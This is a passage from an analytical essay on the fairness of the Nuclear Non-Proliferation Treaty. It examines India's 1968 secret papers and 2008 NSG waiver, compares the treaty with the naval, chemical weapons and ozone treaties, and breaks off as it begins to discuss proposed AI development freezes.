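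This result counts against the simplest version of the claim, that each American cut leads to some restraint by other states. It is much weaker evidence about the other versions. The size of the American arsenal in a given year is the same for every country in the data, so its effect is very hard to separate from everything else that changed at the same time, above all the end of the Cold War. Few states have ever sought the bomb, so there are few cases to study. The arsenal also never came near zero, so the data contain no example of the disarmament that Article VI describes.

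Warhead numbers are a poor measure of good faith because a government can retire thousands of old warheads while refusing to negotiate, and non-weapon states complain about abandoned treaties and the lack of negotiations. Security Council votes are a similarly weak measure because the five weapon states hold a third of the seats and the veto. A better test of the cooperation argument would look at the non-weapon states' own choices.

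Both sides can cite the 1990s, when arsenals shrank fastest. South Africa, Ukraine, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty in that decade, but India and Pakistan tested weapons at the end of it, and North Korea was breaking its promises throughout. The end of the Cold War and domestic politics explain most of these decisions better than the number of American warheads does.

The broken pledge seems to have had some effect on inspection. Brazil declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the weapon states made progress on their own disarmament, and it has not signed the Additional Protocol. Brazil had another motive, because it guards its enrichment technology closely and wants a nuclear-powered submarine. The broken pledge gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to refuse the protocol, but well over a hundred states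 have brought it into force despite the slow pace of disarmament.

The allies' behaviour in 2026 also complicates the sceptics' case. Several European governments are turning to French nuclear weapons for protection, although the American stockpile has not shrunk in the past year. They have lost confidence that Washington would defend them, and a larger American arsenal would do little to restore it.

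## Whether India objected to the hierarchy or to its place in it

If the weapon states have broken their pledge, India's complaint about them looks stronger. A common reply is that India never minded a hierarchy and only wanted a higher place in it. Evidence on this comes from secret papers that Indian officials wrote in April 1968, while deciding how to vote on the treaty, and from the bargain India accepted forty years later, when the United States offered it many of the advantages of a weapon state.

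### The papers of April 1968

In the IDSA brief on India's refusal, A. Vinod Kumar argues that Indian officials posed as idealists to hide their pursuit of national interest. He means this as praise. He relies on three top-secret documents from the files of P. N. Haksar, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

Husain (1968), in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, advised Gandhi on 11 April how India should behave in the General Assembly if it kept to its decision not to sign. He recommended against proposing amendments, since doing so might imply a commitment to join. India should not lead the opposition, which would offend the superpowers, or make pointed remarks about France, which might one day supply nuclear help. It should mention the Chinese threat without overplaying it. If India overplayed the threat, the weapon states might offer better guarantees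 and remove its stated reason for refusing, and Indians who wanted a bomb would gain support.

Husain then went through India's objections one by one. Few governments accepted India's view that the treaty should stop vertical proliferation, and even Romania and Brazil had proposed no amendment on it. He wrote that India could go on using the argument to justify its refusal, but should be aware that "our posture over this is purely tactical". He added that both superpowers had told India privately that they must keep their lead over China while China went on arming. India therefore had some interest in the arsenals it was publicly asking them to freeze.

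He thought little of the American and British offers to open their civil plants to inspection, because a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. He still advised India to raise the subject only lightly, since pressing it would embarrass the Soviet Union.

These passages make it harder to take India's speeches at face value, but Husain did not write that Trivedi's argument was false. He complained that it persuaded nobody, because other governments thought a halt in production belonged in a different treaty. Trivedi's claim that existing arsenals cause new ones could be true even if no delegate in Geneva accepted it.

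Husain also thought some of the objections were good, and he called it "entirely justifiable" to press the weapon states for early steps towards disarmament. Burma wanted a failure to disarm to count as a ground for leaving the treaty, and Romania wanted the parties to consider action if no specific measure followed within five years. He believed such changes would improve the text. India could hardly oppose them, so he suggested welcoming them while saying they did not go far enough. He also found defects in the proposed security guarantee, which covered only the treaty's parties and did not oblige anyone to act.

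A committee of senior civil servants turned this advice into instructions, which Husain sent to the cabinet secretary in *Telegram from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers'* (1968). The archive dates the paper 4 April, but the paper refers to a note of 10 April, so Kumar's date of 18 April is more plausible. The committee decided that India should state its opposition to vertical proliferation "as in the past". Kumar takes this as a rejection of Husain's view, although Husain had also recommended keeping the argument.

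The committee adopted Husain's formula for amendments, voting for them and then explaining that they fell short. It also wanted security guarantees for every non-weapon state, whether or not it signed the treaty, and asked Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy department, to look for improvements to the articles on peaceful technology. Husain had argued for such a study because it might limit the harm to states outside the treaty and because India might have to sign "at some future uncertain date".

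Haksar combined the two papers on 20 April and added an introduction. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) told the prime minister that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our own interests". Kumar treats this phrase as central to understanding the whole episode. But Haksar's example was the peace treaty with Japan, which India had declined to sign because it was "unequal and discriminatory", so he seems to have counted equal treatment among India's interests.

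Haksar also wrote the most cynical line in the three papers. The delegate was to say that any amendments on disarmament did not go far enough, and Haksar added in brackets that "it is safe to predict that they will not". He also asked for special emphasis on vertical proliferation, the argument Husain had just called tactical.

Haksar also wrote that refusing to sign was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open". India, he said, had as much right to nuclear weapons as any other state but recognised that having them was "neither necessary nor desirable". In saying "simply", he conceded that the option mattered. But he was writing for the prime minister and her cabinet, who did not need a show of idealism, when he said that India should not build the weapons.

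### What the papers can prove

The papers show that India had made up its mind before the General Assembly debated the treaty, and that its officials planned to call every likely improvement insufficient. Kumar places the decision earlier, before the superpowers tabled their joint draft in Geneva that March. The papers cannot establish this, because they record a decision already made without showing when the government made it. All three came after the Geneva committee had finished, since a UN General Assembly document of 28 March already refers to the committee's report on the treaty.

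An early decision is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. The superpowers published the basic division between the two classes in August 1967, and Husain noted that no amendment could change it. A government that objected to Articles I and II could therefore know in advance that a better review clause would not satisfy it, and could truthfully call such an amendment insufficient even though saying so was also convenient.

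*The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'*, an article in The National Interest, presented another paper in Haksar's files, dated to about 1968, as his plan for nuclear-armed submarines able to strike deep inside China. Joshi (2017), in *Waiting for the Bomb*, compared it with Haksar's known writing and concluded that he was unlikely to be the author. Joshi thinks it was an unknown writer's book manuscript that ended up in the files. He also found that the foreign ministry's leadership had turned down similar proposals, and that a secret atomic energy department paper of April 1970 argued against a strategic nuclear force. India was keeping the option of nuclear weapons open in 1968, but nobody has shown that it had already decided to build them.

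Kumar also suggests that India wanted to avoid security guarantees because they would have limited its freedom to arm. Husain's advice about China supports him, but the record of the year before does not. In *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*, Jha (1967) reported that India had asked for a guarantee against nuclear threats as well as attacks, from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. He had even drafted a text that combined American and Soviet wording. But Moscow's revised draft mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jha doubted that the Soviets would stay helpful if India refused to sign. By 1968, then, India would probably have had to sign the treaty to get a guarantee. It wanted the protection without signing, which is self-interested but does not mean that it was avoiding protection.

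The political scientist Rohan Mukherjee offers an explanation that lies between principle and security in "India and the International Order of the Cold War," a chapter of *Ascending Order* (2022), his book on rising powers and status. He finds that India supported non-proliferation as long as the negotiations gave it symbolic equality with the great powers and left the nuclear club open to new members. It turned against the treaty when the superpowers' draft closed the club.

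India's conduct fits a demand for symbolic equality better than a wish to keep open its own way into the nuclear club. The common ban on manufacture that Trivedi proposed would have kept India out of the club permanently, but it would also have bound the United States. A sceptic can answer that India risked nothing by making the offer, because the superpowers were never going to accept it. The speeches alone can't settle this, because no one ever tested India's offer.

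### From condemnation to an exemption

Forty years later India had a real offer. The events leading to it began with the nuclear tests of May 1998. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, which condemned India and Pakistan. It demanded that they carry out no more tests and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them. It recalled that under the treaty neither country could "have the status of a nuclear-weapon State", and urged both to join "without delay and without conditions".

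Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told India's parliament that the Security Council's call to stop the programme was unacceptable because such decisions were "the right of every sovereign country", according to the Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998). He also said that "unlike other nuclear weapon states" India had no ambition to keep an exclusive hold on its arsenal. By saying "other", he counted India as a member of the privileged class while suggesting that the class should end.

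Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations said that for his country the issue was "one of security, and not of status", and that India was the one claiming to be the sixth nuclear-weapon state. He accused the five recognised powers of using the Security Council to make their arsenals look legitimate. He added that Pakistan had never questioned the distinction the treaty gave them, but now had to reconsider. Pakistan seems to have changed its view because it was told it could not have the same status.

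American policy towards India changed within a few years. On 18 July 2005, the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005) announced a global partnership between the two countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Bilateral Agreements in 2005*, the statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should have the same benefits as other such states. It avoided "nuclear-weapon State", the treaty's term for the five recognised nuclear powers.

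India had to divide its nuclear industry in two. It listed 35 installations as civil and agreed to open them to IAEA inspectors in stages, while keeping its weapons plants and eight power reactors outside the arrangement. The IAEA's board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August 2008.

The United States then needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the exporting countries that set common rules for nuclear trade. The group had formed mainly in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion. Its guidelines allowed major nuclear sales to a non-weapon state only if inspectors had access to all of that state's nuclear activities, which would have ruled out India. On 6 September 2008 the 45 members waived this condition for India alone. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that they did so by consensus.

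The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists the commitments India made in return. Besides separating its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, India promised to accept the Additional Protocol for the civil plants, to control its exports under the group's own rules and to continue its moratorium on tests. It also promised to support negotiations on a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but did not promise to stop its own production in the meantime. The exemption covered only inspected civil plants, and sales of the most sensitive technology stayed under the group's stricter rules.

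| | Non-weapon state | India since 2008 | Weapon state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden by no treaty it has joined | Not forbidden |
| Inspection | All peaceful nuclear activities | Only the plants it lists as civil | Only what it volunteers |
| Buying reactors and fuel | Allowed | Allowed for inspected plants | Allowed |
| Treaty duty to negotiate disarmament | Yes | None | Yes |

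India thus received most of what a weapon state has in practice, without the legal title or the duty in Article VI. All five weapon states belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1998 they told India to join the treaty without conditions, and in 2008 they let it buy reactors while it stayed outside the treaty and kept its bombs.

India promised not to transfer technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium to states that did not have it, and to support efforts to limit its spread. This promise bears directly on India's motives, because India was agreeing to help enforce the kind of division that Homi Bhabha had resisted in the 1950s and South Africa's Abdul Minty resisted in 2007.

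### Pakistan, Iran and the disarmament groups

In *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), India's foreign minister welcomed a "clean waiver" and called it consistent with India's position on disarmament. In a statement issued during the Vienna meeting, he had repeated India's commitment to the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination" of nuclear weapons. The two statements do not contradict each other, but a government that regards a discriminatory regime as unjust might be expected to show some discomfort at an exemption made for itself alone, and Mukherjee showed none.

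Pakistanis saw the exemption as a promotion for their rival. Farooq wrote in *Joining the Club*, an article in the Pakistani magazine *Newsline*, that the 2005 statement had "bestowed virtual nuclear weapons status on India". Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. American officials cited its record, and their objection was reasonable, since the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China kept building reactors for Pakistan and maintained that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group covered them.

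Iranian officials complained of a double standard. Iran had signed the treaty, and by September 2008 the Security Council had imposed three rounds of sanctions on it over enrichment, while India had refused to sign and could now import fuel. But Iran had also concealed nuclear work for years, breaking commitments that India had never made. India could use this distinction to defend its vote with the United States in September 2005 for the IAEA resolution against Iran. But the vote came two months after the joint statement, and it set India, which had coined the phrase "atomic apartheid," against Iran, which was then using it.

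Disarmament groups were the angriest. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wrote that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised concerns in August and then gave way under American pressure. Ireland and New Zealand belonged to the New Agenda Coalition, which had urged India to join the treaty without weapons. Brazil and South Africa were also members, and the Indian foreign minister thanked both for their support as chairs of the suppliers' group.

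The League's legal case was uneven. It argued that the sales would breach Article I by helping India's weapons programme, since imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs. That is possible, but Ashley Tellis, an adviser to the American negotiators, calculated that India already had far more uranium than its weapons programme needed. The League's argument from the promises of 1995 was stronger. The parties had agreed then that new supply arrangements should require inspection of all the recipient's nuclear facilities and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India offered neither.

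The disaster that critics feared has been slow to arrive. No state has left the treaty since 2008 and India has not tested again, although Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted that the waiver did not directly mention future tests. But the waiver immediately made the treaty less fair. Brazil and South Africa had gained full access to nuclear trade by accepting inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and now a state could gain much the same access without doing so.

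### Arbitrary, or open to newcomers

The exemption can be read as proof that the hierarchy was arbitrary, because the suppliers set aside their rule for a country that Washington wanted as a partner. The Diplomatic Insight's *India and the Quiet Erosion of Non-Proliferation Order* describes a new ranking of states by geopolitical value, and asks why other states outside the treaty could not have the same flexibility with similar safeguards. The exemption can also be read as evidence that the hierarchy is less fixed than its critics say, since India rose through it without any change to Article IX.

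A hierarchy can be both open and arbitrary if outsiders can rise in it only when the insiders find them useful. The suppliers' group judged only India, and its text contains no terms on which Pakistan or Israel could apply. If the suppliers had published general conditions, such as strict export controls and a halt in production, the case that the hierarchy is open would be much stronger, though India would have failed the second condition.

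India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and Pakistan applied soon afterwards. The group decides by consensus, and China argued that members should belong to the treaty. Opponents of India's membership revived the old complaint that India "had it easy" compared with other countries that built the bomb outside the treaty (Stimson Center, 2018). India remains outside the group. It can trade under the group's rules, which it has promised to follow, but it has no vote on them.

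India's official language has changed less than its position. Its diplomats still tell the United Nations that there is no question of India joining the treaty as a non-weapon state, and still call for disarmament without discrimination. They also call India a responsible nuclear-weapon state, a kind of distinction that earlier Indian delegates distrusted when others drew it. Some analysts in New Delhi now speak quite warmly of the treaty. Prasad (2026), writing for the Centre for Joint Warfare Studies, a defence think tank, calls it "universalist in aspiration yet exceptionalist in its recognition of privilege", but credits it with anchoring the expectation that the number of nuclear-armed states should not grow, which is easier to welcome for a country that already has the weapons.

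On the whole, the later evidence supports the sceptics more than the 1968 papers do. In 1968 India refused an unequal treaty partly to protect its own choices, but its officials also disliked the division itself. In 2008 it accepted a privileged exception and helped to maintain a new division between states, while still criticising the old one. India probably always objected to its low place in the hierarchy, but its objection to the hierarchy itself weakened as its status rose.

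### Whether the motive matters

The treaty's cutoff date and the unmet disarmament pledge are facts regardless of what India wanted, and Ireland or South Africa, which have no arsenals to defend, can cite them too. Henry Owen at the State Department had also taken the complaint seriously, and he was not arguing for an Indian bomb. If self-interest discredited an argument, it would also discredit the superpowers' case for the treaty, since both of them gained from it.

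Husain privately rejected the distinction between peaceful and military explosions on scientific grounds, which gave a reason to think that India's objection was wrong, and a reader can check the physics. When he called the argument about vertical proliferation tactical, he was describing India's motive for using it, so that remark counts only against India's sincerity.

India's sincerity matters when a claim rests on its word. Nobody can verify that India would give up its weapons if the others did, or that it would have accepted Trivedi's common ban, and its conduct since 2005 is a reason to be cautious about trusting it. Motive also affects who is entitled to complain. A state that has accepted an exemption is badly placed to reproach others for theirs, though they may still deserve the reproach.

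How to meet the objection depends on the objector's motives. If India would have refused even the equal treaty Trivedi asked for, to keep its option to build nuclear weapons, fairer terms alone might not have persuaded it to join. An exemption did much to meet India's complaint but gave Pakistan a new grievance. It could not have met South Africa's complaint, because South Africa objects to any state having nuclear weapons.

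## How other treaties handled unequal starting positions

Other treaties between states with unequal starting positions have used very different terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each of five naval powers its own limit on capital ship tonnage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons for all its members and requires those that had them to destroy their stocks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gives poorer countries more time to comply and pays much of their cost. Governments' reactions to these terms are evidence of what they resent in an unequal treaty.

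### The naval ratio of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns of more than eight inches. The American documentary series that prints the text, Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these limits:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Ratio for capital ships |
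|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 roughly followed the fleets that the signatories had, or were building, in November 1921. The treaty therefore fixed the powers' ranking as of one date, much as the NPT later did.

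Unlike the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the strongest states give something up at once. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship that the treaty did not list by name, including ships under construction. They had six months to disable these ships and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. France and Italy, which had the smallest allowances, were exempt from this clause. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but battleships were hard to hide, and the powers had to tell one another the size and building dates of each replacement ship.

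Japan abandoned fourteen capital ships it was building or planning, and kept ten against America's eighteen, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. Japan's naval experts had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, because they assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been 43 per cent larger than Japan's, too small by that assumption to win a war in Japanese waters. At 60 per cent, it was 67 per cent larger, which put it above the experts' threshold.

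In return, Japan got a ban on the United States and Britain building or strengthening bases on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, though it accepted similar limits on its own outlying islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that mutual limits would make the American fleet less threatening. He also knew that Japan could not afford an arms race against the only country able to lend it money.

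Some Japanese attacked the treaty at once. One comment, in The American Spirit's *Japan Resents the Washington Setback* (1922), complained that Japan had had its "hands and feet cut off in Washington". It accused the government of dropping the issue of racial discrimination in America out of fear of Western peoples.

Oh (2025), in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*, asks why Japan kept to the lower naval ratio for so long. The worst racial insults came early. In 1919 the Western powers rejected Japan's proposal to write racial equality into the covenant of the League of Nations, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. Yet Japan willingly took part in further naval talks in 1927 and 1930, and a navy committee reported in 1928 that the Washington system had benefited Japan. In June 1930 a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered Japan's delegates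 when they returned from London with a new treaty that allowed Japan about 69 per cent of American strength in smaller warships.

Oh argues that most of Japan's leaders valued recognition as a great power and sound public finances more than extra ships. That consensus collapsed when the Great Depression discredited the policy and the people who ran it. Assassins killed a former finance minister and the prime minister in 1932, and over the next two years the navy forced out its moderate senior officers.

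By October 1934 Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, who had negotiated the 1930 compromise, was telling the other powers that his people would see even a disguised ratio as "a perpetuation of naval inferiority". He also blamed the hostility in Japan on the American immigration law, an explanation that President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed as a smoke screen.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador in Washington delivered a note calling for an end to the ratio system and a "just, fair and adequate" replacement (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). He told reporters that Japan would scrap half its navy if Britain and the United States accepted the same maximum, according to a press report from the time, *Naval Treaty Denounced* (Papers Past).

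In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) replied for the United States that nations should have "equality of security" and not equal armaments, because their defensive needs differ. This was a reasonable argument, since the United States had coasts on two oceans and equal fleets would have left Japan much stronger in its own waters. But the ratio was based on the fleets of 1921, not on any measure of need. Like Nye's defence of the NPT, Hull's argument therefore justified an unequal arrangement with a principle that nobody had used to set its terms.

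There is good reason to doubt Japan's sincerity. The treaty already provided for a conference where the powers could have agreed on lower numbers, and The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called Japan's talk of disarmament "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy". Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, noted that the Japanese press claimed both that Japan could not defend itself without parity and that its navy could already beat the American one. His dispatch, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), linked the demand for parity to plans for controlling East Asia. Grew was hardly neutral, and he wrongly predicted that Japan would compromise once it saw that America was serious.

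Grew also urged the US government to build up to its treaty limit, which it had not yet done. The actual gap between the American and Japanese fleets was therefore smaller than the treaty allowed. Japan's anger in 1934 was as much about the written ratio as about American ships.

Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, so its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Saito's note had denied any intention of naval expansion. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons. The treaty's limit had been 35,000.

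### One ban for everybody

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow any state to keep chemical weapons. *Article IV*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections, requires every party to destroy its stocks. Each state had to begin within two years of the treaty taking effect for it and finish within ten years of the treaty's entry into force on 29 April 1997. States that own the weapons also pay for destroying them and for checking the work, according to *Information About the Convention*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

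The Chemical Weapons Convention's destruction schedule protected states that were giving up weapons while others still had them. *Order of destruction*, in the treaty's verification annex, adopts a "principle of levelling out". Each possessor had to destroy 1 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of it within ten. Each government could therefore watch the others' stocks shrink before it gave up most of its own.

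Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both former possessors of chemical weapons and states that never had them accept inspections of their chemical industry. Any party may also ask for a short-notice inspection of any site on another party's territory, according to a summary on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Governments have been reluctant to use this power, and none had done so by 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed states to extend the final deadline once, by up to five years, to 29 April 2012. Russia and the United States, which had declared most of the world's chemical weapons, missed it, as did Libya after its civil war. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical rocket on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years late, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile was left. Eight states had declared and destroyed a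 total of 72,304 tonnes, according to NACWC.

The two largest possessors, both nuclear-weapon states, had thus broken a clear legal duty. The other parties reacted mildly. In December 2011, when it was clear that the deadline would be missed, they voted 101 to 1 to let the late states finish late, with stated completion dates and closer reporting. Iran cast the only vote against, and no state left the treaty over the delay.

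The most likely reason is that Russia and the United States were visibly doing what they had promised. Destroying nerve gas safely is slow, and the American programme took more than thirty years, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. The deadline still mattered after they missed it, because everyone could see exactly how late they were. Lateness can't be measured this way under Article VI, which sets no date for disarmament.

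The equal rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not prevent cheating or end complaints of discrimination. Syria joined in 2013, and United Nations and OPCW investigators later found that its government had gone on using chemical weapons. Egypt has stayed out because Israel has nuclear weapons and has not joined the NPT. In Egypt's view, equality in chemical weapons would worsen the inequality in nuclear ones. Iran and other developing countries have objected to the Australia Group, whose members restrict chemical exports even to parties that accept inspection.

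India's record under the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some support to its claim that it objected to the nuclear hierarchy itself and did not just want a place in it. India, one of the treaty's eight possessor states, ratified it in September 1996, the same month it voted against the nuclear test ban at the General Assembly. It accepted inspections and gave up real weapons under a rule that applied to every state, and the Indian authority says it finished destroying them ahead of the OPCW's schedule. The support is limited, because India valued its chemical weapons far less than its nuclear option and may have found them easy to give up.

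### More time and money for latecomers

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used to put out fires. Rich countries had released nearly all of these chemicals. Under a single timetable, a country where few families owned a refrigerator would have had to give up the cheapest coolant at the same time as the United States.

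UNEP's original text of *Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay each cut in ozone-depleting chemicals by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year and stayed under that limit during the delay. The limit was well below what people in rich countries were using, but it left room for enormous growth. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990, so they could together have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in the mid-1980s. The rich countries therefore needed their cooperation to protect the ozone layer.

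In the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, rich countries promised only to "facilitate" access to substitutes and aid, and China and India stayed out. At talks in 1990, delegates from Brazil, China, Egypt and India reported on studies of what compliance would cost them, according to UNEP's record. One delegation wanted to pay from the World Bank's existing resources, but the developing countries wanted new money and got it. The amended protocol created a Multilateral Fund, whose contributions must be additional to other aid. The fund meets "all agreed incremental costs" (UNEP), meaning the extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Because the costs must be agreed, the fund's committee can refuse a claim, but rich and poor countries have seven seats each on it.

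The fund began with a three-year budget of 160 million dollars, which could rise to 240 million if more countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The amended text also recognizes that poorer countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. A country that cannot meet its targets because the help was inadequate can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Until they decide, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it. The NPT has no provision linking the two sides' duties in this way.

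The rich countries have continued to pay. In 2023 the parties agreed on a three-year budget of almost a billion dollars, the largest so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' special treatment ends as each grace period expires. Rich countries stopped making nearly all their CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Checking compliance depends on the figures that governments report and on measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. In November 2025 the parties were still discussing how to cover regions without monitoring stations (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

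The Montreal Protocol also has a cutoff date. Under UNEP's amended text of *Article 5*, a developing country qualifies for the delay if its consumption was below the threshold at some time before 1 January 1999. China therefore still qualifies, although it now has the world's second-largest economy. Rich countries complain about this and about the size of the fund, but poorer ones have had little reason to call the date unjust.

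### The treaties compared

| | Naval treaty | Chemical weapons | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | The three largest navies scrapped ships | Each possessor paid for its own stock | Rich countries cut first and pay into the fund |
| Dates | Scrapping within 18 months | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | A timetable for each chemical |
| Checks | Powers notified one another | International inspectors | Reported figures and air measurements |
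| Changing class | Only if all five agreed | Difference ends when the stock is gone | Each delay runs out |
| Changing the rules | All five must agree | Majority of parties, with no vote against | For faster cuts, two-thirds, including most rich and most poorer parties |
| Main complaint of discrimination | Japan's lower ratio | Israel's nuclear weapons; export controls | Too little help, before 1990 |

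The treaties also differ in who can change their terms. Japan could not raise its battleship ratio without the consent of Britain and the United States, so it could only bargain or leave. Any party to the chemical weapons treaty can block an amendment, so the former possessors have no special veto. The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten the cuts by a vote that binds everyone, but neither developed nor developing countries can impose them on the other group. The NPT gives each of the five weapon states a veto over amendments, as the naval treaty did for every member, but no NPT party can end the whole treaty by giving notice, as Japan could.

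These cases are hard to compare because the weapons and chemicals they restricted differed in value. Governments could give up nerve gas with fairly little military loss, since soldiers with masks and suits can fight through it and the strongest states had other weapons. Chemical companies were ready to sell replacements for CFCs. The ozone treaty has struggled where no substitute exists. Aircraft, for example, still carry a banned halon to put out fires because nothing else works as well. No government has found a substitute for the nuclear bomb that deters as well at the same price.

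The terms may therefore have been fair because little was at stake. States can readily accept deadlines, inspectors and equal rules for weapons they hardly need. If so, copying the chemical weapons treaty's clauses into the NPT would not have avoided the dispute over unequal treatment, because the weapon states would have refused to sign.

Comparing the same treaty at two points in time avoids some of this difficulty. The ozone treaty dealt with the same chemicals and the same countries in 1987 and 1990, and China and India joined after the rich countries promised money. But the parties had also decided by then to phase out CFCs completely, and their restrictions on trade with outsiders made staying out more expensive. Still, the two governments had asked for money and technology, and they joined when they got a credible promise of both.

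### What governments resented

Unequal terms alone explain little about whether states accept a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan a lower ratio of capital ships than Britain and the United States, yet Japanese governments defended the ratio for eight years, with considerable public support in 1930. Poorer countries accept separate terms under the Montreal Protocol on ozone because those terms help them. Governments seem to judge separate terms by what they get in return and whether they have a say in changing them.

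Permanence better explains Japan's anger, even though the naval treaty had an expiry date. Matsudaira complained of "perpetuation" because he expected the next treaty to keep Japan in the same place. The political scientist Steven Ward, whose work Oh discusses, argues that a rising state turns against the international order when its path to higher status looks permanently blocked. Mukherjee puts more weight on whether the procedure is open and fair. Oh objects that the clearest signs of exclusion came in 1919 and 1924, years before Japan left. His dates are right, but they show only that the grievance was not enough on its own. Japanese hardliners could point to the ratio as an insult when the Depression brought the public round to them.

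An expiry date does not solve the problem of unequal terms. The Washington Naval Treaty's expiry provision gave Japan a lawful way out, and Japan used it to end the treaty's limits on every navy. The NPT is permanent and more widely resented, but it has lasted much longer.

The record of the other two treaties best fits the explanation that unequal treaties cause resentment when promises go unkept. Developing countries distrusted the ozone treaty while it offered them only vague help, and most of that distrust faded once its fund began paying. Parties to the chemical weapons treaty accepted years of delay by the two states with the largest stockpiles because inspectors could confirm that those stockpiles were being destroyed. The nuclear-weapon states' promise in Article VI specifies neither a payment nor a deadline, and those states have stopped negotiating.

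The two explanations apply to different governments. A permanent lower rank angers states that want the privilege for themselves, as Japan did and India later did. A state like South Africa, which does not want nuclear weapons, has more reason to resent the broken promise.

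## What proposed AI agreements would freeze, and for whom

Governments have never agreed to freeze AI development. Proposed terms for a freeze exist only in draft agreements, an American export rule that never took full effect, and open letters. These proposals can be compared with the NPT by asking whether one rule binds everyone, who keeps what they already have, who decides, and whether the limit ever ends.

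### What there is to freeze

A freeze on warheads is easy to picture because inspectors can count them and each one stays about as destructive from year to year. If every state stopped making them, as Trivedi proposed in 1967, each would keep roughly the arsenal it had.

AI has no stock of that kind. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An agreement could limit the training, the chips, the research that improves training, or what the finished models can do.

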